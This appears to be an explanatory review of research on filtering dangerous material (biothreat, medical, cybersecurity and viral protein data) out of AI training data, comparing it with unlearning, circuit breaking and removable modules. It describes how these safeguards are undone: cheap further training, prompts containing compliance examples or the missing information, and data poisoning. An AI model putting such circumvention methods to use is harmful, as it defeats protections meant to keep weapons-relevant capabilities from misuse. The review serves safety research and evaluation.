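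The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The weak version filters the web documents the same way but uses the classifier in mid-training, the last eleventh of the training, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

Every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to reach that total. One model trained on the whole unfiltered corpus, so any large difference between it and the filtered models should come from the filter.

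The strong filter removed a lot of harmless text. For another model, O'Brien and colleagues removed only the documents that the classifier rated as more likely than not to be about biothreats, which made up just 0.94% of the web documents. If those ratings are right, about nine in ten of the documents the strong filter removed were about something else.

The filter's list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but the test's web documents all came from those the list had already flagged, so it couldn't miss any of them. The 98% therefore measures how well the list catches scientific papers like the ones it came from, along with versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. A web page that covered the subject in everyday language might have passed the filter, and the study doesn't estimate how many such pages there were.

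### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

The wording of exam questions often reveals the answers. Suppose a question asks why bakers cut the top of a loaf before baking it, and the options are "for luck", "to cool it", "to save flour" and "to let the loaf expand without tearing the crust at random". Someone who has never baked would probably choose the last one, because it is longer and more specific.

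WMDP-Bio has the same weakness, so always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. That rule requires no knowledge of biology, yet it achieves three-quarters of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing (the model scored 52.8%). When O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, the models still scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, nearly a third of the test.

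The researchers therefore made two stricter tests. One leaves out those 405 questions. The other doesn't show the model a list of options. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the question as correct if the right answer has the highest adjusted probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average score on four general tests in the last column.

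| Model | Full test | Without the 405 questions | Without a list of options | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models score close to chance when questions come without a list of options. Filtering hardly changed their general scores. The model trained with the weak filter has a higher average, but almost all of the gain comes from one reading test, so it's poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

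With the options visible, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, even after the researchers removed the 405 questions. Some of this may come from shortcuts in the remaining questions, some from knowledge of ordinary biology, and some from documents the filter missed. The experiment can't show how much each contributes. Being less used to exams doesn't explain why the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one. When the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, both gained about two points and the gap remained.

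A model can score at chance even if it has learned some of the subject. If it had learned 2% of the answers and picked the rest at random, it would average 26.5%, which is too close to 25% to distinguish with 1,076 questions. The stricter format, which removes the answer options, is also hard for models that have learned the subject fairly well. One of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion weights, scored 72% on the full test but only 46% without the options. A filtered model could therefore have the kind of thin knowledge that matters for reinforcement learning and still score as if it had none.

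The matching unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full test, whereas six other open models of similar size or smaller scored between 61% and 72%. Developers who train on trillions of tokens would have more knowledge to keep out, and the same filter would let through more documents.

### Resistance to further training

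A comparison with circuit breaking gives the clearest sign that the knowledge was missing and not merely suppressed. Like RMU, circuit breaking retrains a finished model to disrupt its internal activity on text from the forget domain, but it makes that activity unlike the original rather than pushing it in a random direction. On ordinary tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biothreats. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but the protection from circuit breaking quickly wore off. Almost any training can disturb suppression and let the suppressed knowledge return, but the filtered models seem to have had little knowledge to recover.

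In the harder test, the models were trained on biology papers from a collection assembled by WMDP's developers, which was also the source of many of the exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models improved over 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens, but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after only a little training. The longest of the ten earlier studies in the paper's comparison ran for 3,000 steps.

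The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, so that figure doesn't mark the point at which the filter failed. It also doesn't transfer easily to other studies. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments, about 100,000 tokens were enough to undo filtering, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the 300 million here.

The difference is probably due largely to what each study measured. A model can get much better at predicting medical text by picking up the vocabulary and style that appear in every paper, while answering a particular exam question may depend on a fact that appears in only a few. The studies also differed in their filters, subjects and model sizes. The exam is the more relevant measure for keeping specific facts out of a model, but a model that has quickly become fluent in a subject may also learn its facts more easily.

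### Training on false papers

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make relearning harder by teaching models false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors throughout, then added the rewritten papers to the mid-training data. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions. It didn't help on most other tests, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

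False papers shouldn't teach a model true facts, so the researchers suspect that training on text that resembled biology writing made the model better at exploiting hints in the questions. If they are right, a higher score after further training doesn't necessarily mean the model has regained the missing knowledge.

Multiple-choice questions are a serious problem for any test of reinforcement learning, because the model's score could rise a long way without the model learning any biology. The model would earn a reward about a quarter of the time by guessing, so it would have some early successes to learn from. Training would then strengthen whatever led to correct choices, including a preference for long answers.

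### What the results suggest about reinforcement learning

Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles revived nothing, so reinforcement learning on an unrelated subject such as mathematics seems unlikely to bring back many facts. But Wang and colleagues showed that practice on single steps can make a rare multi-step success much more common. The Wikipedia test couldn't have shown this effect, because the articles gave the models no practice at reasoning.

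The test with biology papers is even weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning wouldn't supply such text. These models had 6.9 billion weights and no training in extended reasoning, and they scored only about 44% on MMLU, so they probably couldn't infer much of what was missing. A stronger model trained on the same filtered text might do considerably better.

The evaluations also don't measure how often the filtered models could produce a correct answer in their own words over hundreds of attempts. The stricter test checks only whether the right answer is more probable than three alternatives. A model could find the right answer less probable than one of the alternatives and still write it occasionally, or find it the most probable of the four and almost never write it, because it would usually write something else. Pass@k on open questions would be more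 informative.

### Cheap computing and expensive data

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps of training already has the computer and code to run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single retraining run like those in the study would cost about $50 in computing, and less than $100. They treat one such run as enough to undo the filter. This slightly overstates its effect, because the filtered models were still behind at the end, but a run several times longer would still be cheap.

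The estimate assumes that a suitable dataset is already available, which Maiwald and colleagues note may not be true. They add that some people who want to retrain a model may lack the skill to do it.

The argument that filtering is durable in practice rests on the difficulty of getting good training text, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that someone else might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to produce suitable text. WMDP is also a fairly harmless proxy. Truly dangerous material could be much harder to collect, since few people know enough to recognise it.

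This argument is reasonable, but the $200,000 is a weak guide to the cost. It paid for thousands of exam questions written by experts as well as for the collections of text. Only the first person to do the work has to bear the cost, because others can copy the dataset or the retrained model for almost nothing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset relates to the results of training on it. They distinguish resistance from robustness, and hope only that filtering will hold against people who have little data.

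Reinforcement learning would need a reliable way to check the model's answers instead of explanatory texts. In experimental biology, developing one would also take experts or laboratory work, so the obstacle might be just as large.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model doesn't need to know a fact if its prompt contains it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version gave a model only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

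The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book questions and nearly as well as the unfiltered model on open-book ones. So the filter had removed facts but left the models able to understand and use text about the subject, as one would expect when general biology and ordinary language remain in the corpus. Filtering is therefore weak protection when a model can search the web.

Circuit breaking did better when the answer was in the prompt. A model treated with it often still failed, because the method disrupts how the model handles the whole subject. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model combined some of the strengths of both, and also held up better when the prompt included example questions and answers. But further training can remove the circuit breaking, as the Wikipedia test showed. None of the defences the researchers tested held against further training combined with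 information in the prompt.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues argued that this weakness had limited importance, because anyone who can find dangerous information with a search tool can read it themselves, and the model adds little. O'Brien has since changed position. Models now carry out long technical tasks for their users, so they can greatly help even someone who already has the relevant documents. O'Brien now thinks the paper made filtering look too reassuring, and that filtering alone isn't enough for models with public weights.

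The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users, such as registered scientists, access to a database of the missing material.

### Facts, willingness and skills

Two earlier teams filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. They suggested that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour is to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for propensities, such as readiness to comply, but not for precise knowledge.

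They tested the idea on two models from one of those teams, each with 1.7 billion weights and trained to follow instructions. Only one had trained on filtered text. That model was only slightly better than the other at resisting further training that taught it to comply with harmful requests, and it was considerably worse at resisting when the prompt contained examples of compliance. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well, so it was possible to defend against the requests.

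This fits the hypothesis, but two small models aren't enough to establish it. The filter for toxic text also came from a different team, and it is hard to tell from the result whether that filter was poor or filtering itself is limited.

Skills are harder to classify than facts or willingness. Finding a flaw in a program takes some specialised knowledge but mostly ordinary programming skill, which no developer of a general model would want to remove. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has tried to separate the two. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish.

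Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from both the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeds about four times in five, so it hasn't lost the skill. This is a much weaker result than the biology scores, which were close to guessing, and it's what the hypothesis would predict for a skill that is mostly general programming. The published figures don't show how much of the reduction came from filtering the corpus and how much from the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot evidently didn't want to filter the corpus and then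 reward the model for practising the same skill.

### Anthropic's results and the dispute over cost

Differences in measurement explain much of why O'Brien and colleagues' filters appear far more successful than the one Chen and colleagues used at Anthropic. Chen and colleagues' filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing on WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues' two filters removed 42% and 46% of the margin on the full multiple-choice test. Their models scored near guessing only in the stricter format, which Chen and colleagues didn't use.

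The filters also differed in that Anthropic's classifier targeted harmful content about weapons, while the list of terms removed almost any document that discussed the surrounding science in technical language. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology at their chosen setting. They left the effect of further training to later work, so their results don't show whether the more selective filter's effects are any less durable.

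Filtering may not need perfect labels. Rathi and Radford report that filtering individual tokens works even when some labels are wrong. O'Brien and colleagues removed almost a tenth of the corpus with so little damage that they came to see filtering too little as a more common problem than filtering too much.

Anthropic reached a less favourable view of filtering and chose not to rely on it against chemical and biological weapons, according to Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei expects that making it work would have required removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. Anthropic also expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research. It prefers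 classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

O'Brien replied that this account leaves out the details needed to judge it: how elaborate the filter was, whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In O'Brien's experience, replacing the flagged documents with general biology text prevents most of the damage to a model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

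Neither side has published evidence that would settle this. The O'Brien study shows that a small model can lose knowledge of one subject and keep its general test scores, but those tests mostly cover school and university knowledge, so they wouldn't show whether a model had become less useful to a working virologist. Anthropic is concerned with practical help from much stronger models, for which it has given no figures.

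O'Brien also suggests a way to avoid some of the drawbacks of filtering. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered text and release it to nearly everyone, then train a copy on the removed documents for scientists who register. This is possible because a filtered model can learn the missing subject from enough good text, which is also why filtering is fragile.

A more basic objection is that even a perfect filter wouldn't stop a model from looking the information up. Preventing that would require other safeguards, such as monitoring conversations or training the model to refuse, and a developer with reliable versions of those might not need the filter. This objection is strong only if the developer keeps the model's weights private, because neither safeguard would last once the weights were public.

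## Medical text removed document by document and token by token

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, so their results can't show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, filtered the same corpus in several ways, and deliberately added mistakes to the filter's labels. They used medicine as a harmless proxy for dangerous skills, since models this small would be too weak to score measurably on tests of those skills. They aimed to remove the models' knowledge of medicine but keep their knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

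### French from English web pages

Rathi and Radford had a reason to consider pieces of text smaller than whole documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, picked up some French although its developers had removed non-English pages from its corpus. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) used a language detector and found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or 0.025%. Some English pages contained bits of French. One writer preferred the word "parfum" to "perfume", and another quoted a French saying and translated it.

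The researchers gave GPT-2 a few pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 when translating into English. That beat several earlier systems that had learned without translated examples, though the best such system scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored only 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary.

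The gap between the two directions suggests how a skill can come from fragments. According to Radford and colleagues, the model scored higher when translating into English because it only had to recognise enough of the French and could then rely on the fluent English it learned from the rest of the corpus. Writing French takes grammar and spelling that the model couldn't learn from the English pages. French also shares much of its vocabulary with English, so the same amount of Finnish would probably have taught the model much less.

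Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found that the training text of Google's PaLM model happened to include over 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages. In small-scale experiments, such text substantially improved models' translations, though the effect shrank as the models grew.

### Hiding tokens instead of discarding pages

A document filter keeps or removes whole pages, so it can't remove the French text from an English page without removing the English too. Medical text is also scattered across pages about other subjects. Only about 23% of the educational web pages in Rathi and Radford's corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document filter classed 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. It therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still left medical remarks on many of the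 pages it kept.

Their token filter uses context to label each token, since "virus" might refer to a disease or a computer program. To get its training examples, they used an interpretability tool that breaks the internal activity of an existing model, Gemma 2, into recognisable topics. They then tried two ways of using the labels. Suppose the filter labels "treated the sprain with ice" as medical in the sentence "The hikers treated the sprain with ice and walked home".

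- With loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but training doesn't adjust it to predict the medical phrase.
- With removal, a blank placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads the phrase.

The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects, except that token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology.

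The methods differed more when the models answered questions in their own words. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong bacteria, and the model trained with loss masking gave bullying and social media as the cause. A stronger language model graded answers to many such questions and rated those from the token-filtered models at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering reduced correctness less.

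Even after a drop of that size, the model might still produce some correct answers for reinforcement learning to build on. Suppose an unfiltered model answers 40% of questions correctly and filtering reduces this twentyfold, to 2%. If every question were equally hard, a group of 16 attempts at one question would contain a correct answer about 28% of the time, often enough for training to start. More likely, the remaining successes are concentrated on the easiest questions, and the model would almost never get the rest right. Rathi and Radford didn't test reinforcement learning or measure success over many attempts, so we can't tell from their results how much capability it could recover.

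### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

Rathi and Radford mainly measure filtering by its compute slowdown, which is the computing used to train a filtered model divided by the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For example, if a filtered model took 3,000 hours to train and an unfiltered one would match it after 100 hours on the same machines, the slowdown is 30. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

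These ratios can also be expressed as differences in model size. Larger models in the study trained on proportionally more text, so the computing needed rose roughly with the square of the number of weights. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 (√30) times smaller. The document-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

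The same calculation for 7,000 gives an unfiltered model with about 22 million weights. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure apparently comes from extending the trend beyond the measured range. Token removal clearly worked far better than document filtering, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact number.

In early tests, unfiltered models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights were too weak to score usefully on the medical exams. A filtered model could therefore have scored near chance and still retained as much medical knowledge as a mid-sized unfiltered model.

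Both kinds of filtering produced larger slowdowns in larger models. But the slowdown is measured against an unfiltered model, which also improves with size. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. A larger filtered model may well know more medicine than a smaller one, despite its larger slowdown.

Filtering was also about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered. Later training on filtered text evidently doesn't erase what a model has already learned, so filtering only the final stages is a poor way for a developer to save work.

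### Mistakes in the labels

To test how much a filter's errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels from their best token classifier, which left some medical tokens in the training text and removed some harmless ones. They trained models with up to 521 million parameters on each version of the text.

Small increases in the error rate weakened filtering sharply, and further increases mattered less. The slowdown followed a power law, so each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor. In a made-up example where that factor is four, a slowdown of 160 at 11% error loses most of its protection by 22%, where it falls to 40, and then drops to 10 at 44%.

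The invented example starts at 11% because the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how well a nearly perfect filter would work. The experiment also flips labels at random, which leaves isolated medical words all over the corpus. But a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of text repeatedly, such as home remedies described in everyday language. A model might learn more from one topic left intact than from the same number of scattered words, but this experiment can't test that.

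A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. Aggressive filtering removes nearly all the medical text and much of everything else, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left. As aggressively filtered models grew larger, they came closer to the intended combination of poor medical ability and good general ability. At any given size, however, they were worse at both medicine and other subjects than models filtered less aggressively.

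In Glarou and Jaggi's study, which used the same proxy domain, the unintended damage was mostly to biology. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, their document filter would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. They lowered the threshold until the filter removed a fifth of all tokens. It then caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. The resulting models predicted ordinary web text slightly better than an unfiltered model did, perhaps because they had trained on more of it. However, the largest model's error on the correct answers to biology questions rose about a third as much as it did for medical questions.

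Good labels may be hard to obtain for a truly dangerous subject, but Rathi and Radford found that token classifiers still work fairly well when trained on poor ones. A classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than one trained on token labels. A strong token classifier could also outperform the weaker one that produced its training labels, but a document classifier could not.

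### Whether much larger models could learn from the residue

Rathi and Radford suspect that filtering may not keep getting more effective as models grow. A large and capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. They call this possibility U-shaped scaling, because a filtered model's relative ability would fall with size and then rise again.

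No study has yet found such a reversal. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger, across the whole range. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral sequences out of the training data for protein models and found that the disadvantage can also grow within a single training run.

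Roland and colleagues suggest why the gap widens. A small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model has already learned those, so more of its further improvement on a subject like virology has to come from virology papers. The filtered model doesn't have those papers, so it falls further behind.

Rathi and Radford's results also suggest that a subject's share of the corpus matters more than its absolute amount. Their largest model trained on about thirty times as much text as their smallest. The same filter would have missed about thirty times as many medical tokens, yet the slowdown increased. If a fixed number of missed tokens were enough to teach a model medicine, the largest models should have been the first to benefit.

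The case for an eventual reversal is less direct. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) argue that larger models need more accurate filters. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents an attack needs stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow, so a filter that misses a fixed share of unwanted documents lets through more than enough at large scale. The comparison is limited, because training a model to give a particular response is much simpler than teaching it a subject.

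The translation experiments by Briakou and colleagues may be a closer comparison. Larger models depended less on translated examples, perhaps because they could work out more from separate text in each language. A large model might similarly piece together a filtered subject from related ones. However, the full PaLM model was also trained on a great deal of ordinary text in many languages, more than a filter would leave on a dangerous subject.

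The evidence against a reversal comes only from models with at most 5 billion weights that hadn't been through reinforcement learning. Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion. A model could fall further behind on average and still produce the occasional correct answer that reinforcement learning needs. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether later training stages would strengthen or weaken the separation their method creates.

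Rathi and Radford think filtering would be useful even if the trend reversed. A model that had to work out a dangerous subject from fragments would reason about it at length, giving an automatic monitor more text in which to spot the problem. Such monitoring would help only if the developer kept the weights private.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

If a filter will always miss something, a developer could instead try to control where in the model the missed material ends up. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treat three kinds of training text differently:

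- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe trains the rest of the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text, which may include missed documents, trains the whole model in the normal way.

After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates missed documents because of an effect called absorption. Once labelled text has trained the reserved weights on a subject, the model relies heavily on them to predict text about it, so unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly different kinds of text updated different weights. Even without labels, text on the unwanted subject updated the reserved weights much more strongly than other text did.

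They first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, only 0.7% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the rest of the model, compared with all of it under an ordinary filter.

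Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging given the worry about U-shaped scaling. But these are tiny models, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words. Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia was a harder test, since articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. In a model with 254 million weights, the method removed more biology than either of two filters when performance on other subjects was equal. It needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

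Roland and colleagues use a similar approach, with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They want a company to be able to train one model and switch on the virology module only for trusted users. A developer could also delete the modules before publishing the weights. When all the text on these subjects was labeled, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and required one training run instead of five.

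The modules had a clear advantage when half of the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues compared each model with an unfiltered one and report how far through its training the unfiltered model was when it predicted the unwanted subjects equally well. The figure was 85% for the filtered model and 60% for the model with its modules deleted. A filter that catches only half the material therefore achieves very little, which agrees with the label-noise experiment.

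That is better, but a model that reaches 60% has lost much less than "removed" suggests. This may be partly because labelled subject text also changed the shared weights about half the time, a compromise that helped the model learn the subject well when the module was on. The two studies used different data and designs, so they don't show how many missed documents such a method could tolerate in a large general model.

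### How much medical text undoes a filter

Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on 0.10 million tokens of medical text, or 2.09 million with added suppression. O'Brien and colleagues' models were still behind after 300 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predict text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well they answer questions.

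Glarou and Jaggi's medical text came from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each update used about 41,000 tokens, so the filtered model caught up in two or three updates and the suppressed model in about fifty. Two or three updates can teach a model the style of a medical paper, but not much medicine. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it probably had little practice with that style either. A filtered model could therefore make up for missing facts by getting better at the style.

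The evidence for this comes from Glarou and Jaggi, who tested each model on medical questions when it matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text. The table shows how much larger each model's error on the correct answers was than the unfiltered model's. A difference of zero would mean it had caught up.

| Model size (weights) | Filtered, before retraining | Filtered, on matching PubMed | Filtered and suppressed, before retraining | Filtered and suppressed, on matching PubMed |
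|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 | 3.91 | 2.84 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 | 4.27 | 2.71 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 | 5.33 | 2.32 |

Retraining completely undid the filter's effect on predicting text, but the filtered models didn't recover at all on the questions. The gap of 1.37 before retraining means that, on average, the filtered model gave each token of a correct answer about a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model did. After retraining, the gap was slightly wider. Part of the increase may be a side effect, since retraining also made the models a little worse at non-medical questions.

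The suppressed models recovered some of their lost performance, which suggests that part of their very large initial error was superficial. They still ended with a larger deficit than the models with filtering alone. When Glarou and Jaggi retrained the models with 1 billion weights for longer, on about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still resisted retraining better than the document-filtered one on medical questions. But by then it did no better than a model with token filtering alone. On PubMed text, by contrast, suppression had withstood retraining on about nine times as many tokens as token filtering had.

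Although both studies measured text prediction, Shilov and colleagues needed 85 to 92 million tokens to undo their two biology filters, nearly a thousand times as many as Glarou and Jaggi needed for medicine. The difference may come from what the unfiltered models had learned. Shilov's unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology articles, and the test used more articles of the same kind. A filtered model therefore couldn't catch up just by learning a style that was new to both models. It needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had trained on.

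Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing a document filter took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's representations of a subject. For token removal, the ratio was 13. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, undoing even the weaker filter took about 6.5 times as many tokens. A claim that filtering is "ten times more durable" therefore means little without the test, the retraining text and the unfiltered model's performance.

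Question answering is the more relevant measure for reinforcement learning, because an automatic check rewards correct answers, not convincing imitations of medical papers. By that measure, a few updates on PubMed text gave the filtered models nothing new for a reward to strengthen. But the error on correct answers is averaged over thousands of questions, so it could stay high even if a model learned to answer a handful of them, which would be enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

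## Protein models trained without viral sequences

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In October 2026 they reported that removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins. Further training on the removed sequences reversed this for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

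### What a protein language model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and nearly all proteins use the same 20 kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter and a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model of the kind in this study learns by predicting hidden letters. It estimates the probability of each possible letter from the ones on both sides. A model that had learned nothing would give each letter a probability of about 5%.

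To do better, the model has to learn the patterns that evolution has left in the sequences. According to *Evaluating the advancements in protein language models for encoding strategies*, amino acids that have stayed the same through evolution are often critical to a protein's function. If a model assigns a changed amino acid a very low probability at some position, the change probably damages the protein, so researchers can also use the model to rank mutations without testing every one in a laboratory.

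### Why developers filter

Protein models don't hold conversations, so teaching them to decline dangerous requests makes little sense. Once the weights are public, the developer also can't screen how people use them. The remaining safeguard is to filter the training data. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that data related to viruses was removed from the training set of ESM3's downloadable version as a safety measure. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, also excludes certain viruses.

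Maiwald and colleagues call filtering the safeguard of choice for large, general-purpose biological models. But Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of them. Over half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models. Among the biology-specific models with safeguards, 35%, or about six models, filtered their training data. The AI Security Institute describes specialised biological models as typically open-weight, though Epoch AI found published weights for only about 23% of the models in its survey.

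Only a few developers rely on filtering, but they include some of the most prominent. Other teams also build on such models. Epoch AI counted 253 models that started from an existing one, including 58 that started from ESM-2, the family whose design Maiwald and colleagues used.

### Four filters and an unfiltered twin

The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, they trained one model on the full data and the others on filtered versions. The narrowest of the four filters removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the sequences. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, about 4.8%. Each filter removed everything the narrower ones did. At 3 billion weights, the team trained only the unfiltered model and the models for the two broadest filters.

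The main advance on earlier work was the comparison with unfiltered models that were otherwise identical. In 2025, Black and colleagues had retrained Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had left out, and some of its abilities improved. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so they couldn't tell how much of the ability lost to filtering they had restored.

Filtering proteins is also easier than filtering text. Sequence databases usually record which organism a protein came from, so the filter doesn't have to judge what a document is about. A protein sequence also doesn't contain stray excluded material the way an English web page can contain a French proverb. The broadest filter probably left very few viral sequences in the data, so the models are more like one that never learned a subject than one that learned a little of it.

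### What filtering took away

The broadest filter lowered the probability that a model with 650 million weights assigned to the correct amino acid in a viral protein by about 15% on average, compared with the same model trained on unfiltered data. The narrowest filter lowered it by about 10%, although the broadest removed about 42 times as many sequences. On nonviral proteins, the difference was less than 1% at every model size.

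Maiwald and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, scoring agreement as a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Filtering lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion. The smaller models showed no clear loss. In a third test, the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering reduced precision on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million weights and 2.8 points at 3 billion. In the largest models, it slightly improved precision on other proteins.

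The effect grew with model size mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the correlation rose by almost the same amount with and without filtering. Rathi and Radford found a similar widening in language models, as did Roland and colleagues, but both groups gave their larger models more text. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data, so the widening doesn't depend on a bigger corpus.

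The effects behind these averages varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost ability to predict hidden amino acids. It was also the only family for which the mutation test showed a clear loss. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so filtering had more ability to remove. For many other viruses, filtering changed little because even the unfiltered model hadn't learned much about them. ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins, and filtering might cause a larger loss in a better model design.

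The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so random variation could explain some of the differences between sizes. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appears in three different tests.

### Recovery for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the sequences the filter had removed, and recorded when each model matched its unfiltered counterpart. The costs in the table are their compute estimates, converted to dollars at the paper's rate of $4 an hour for a high-end AI chip. Each cost is a range because they checked the models only at intervals.

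| Model size (weights) | Restoring the prediction of hidden amino acids | Restoring the ranking of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
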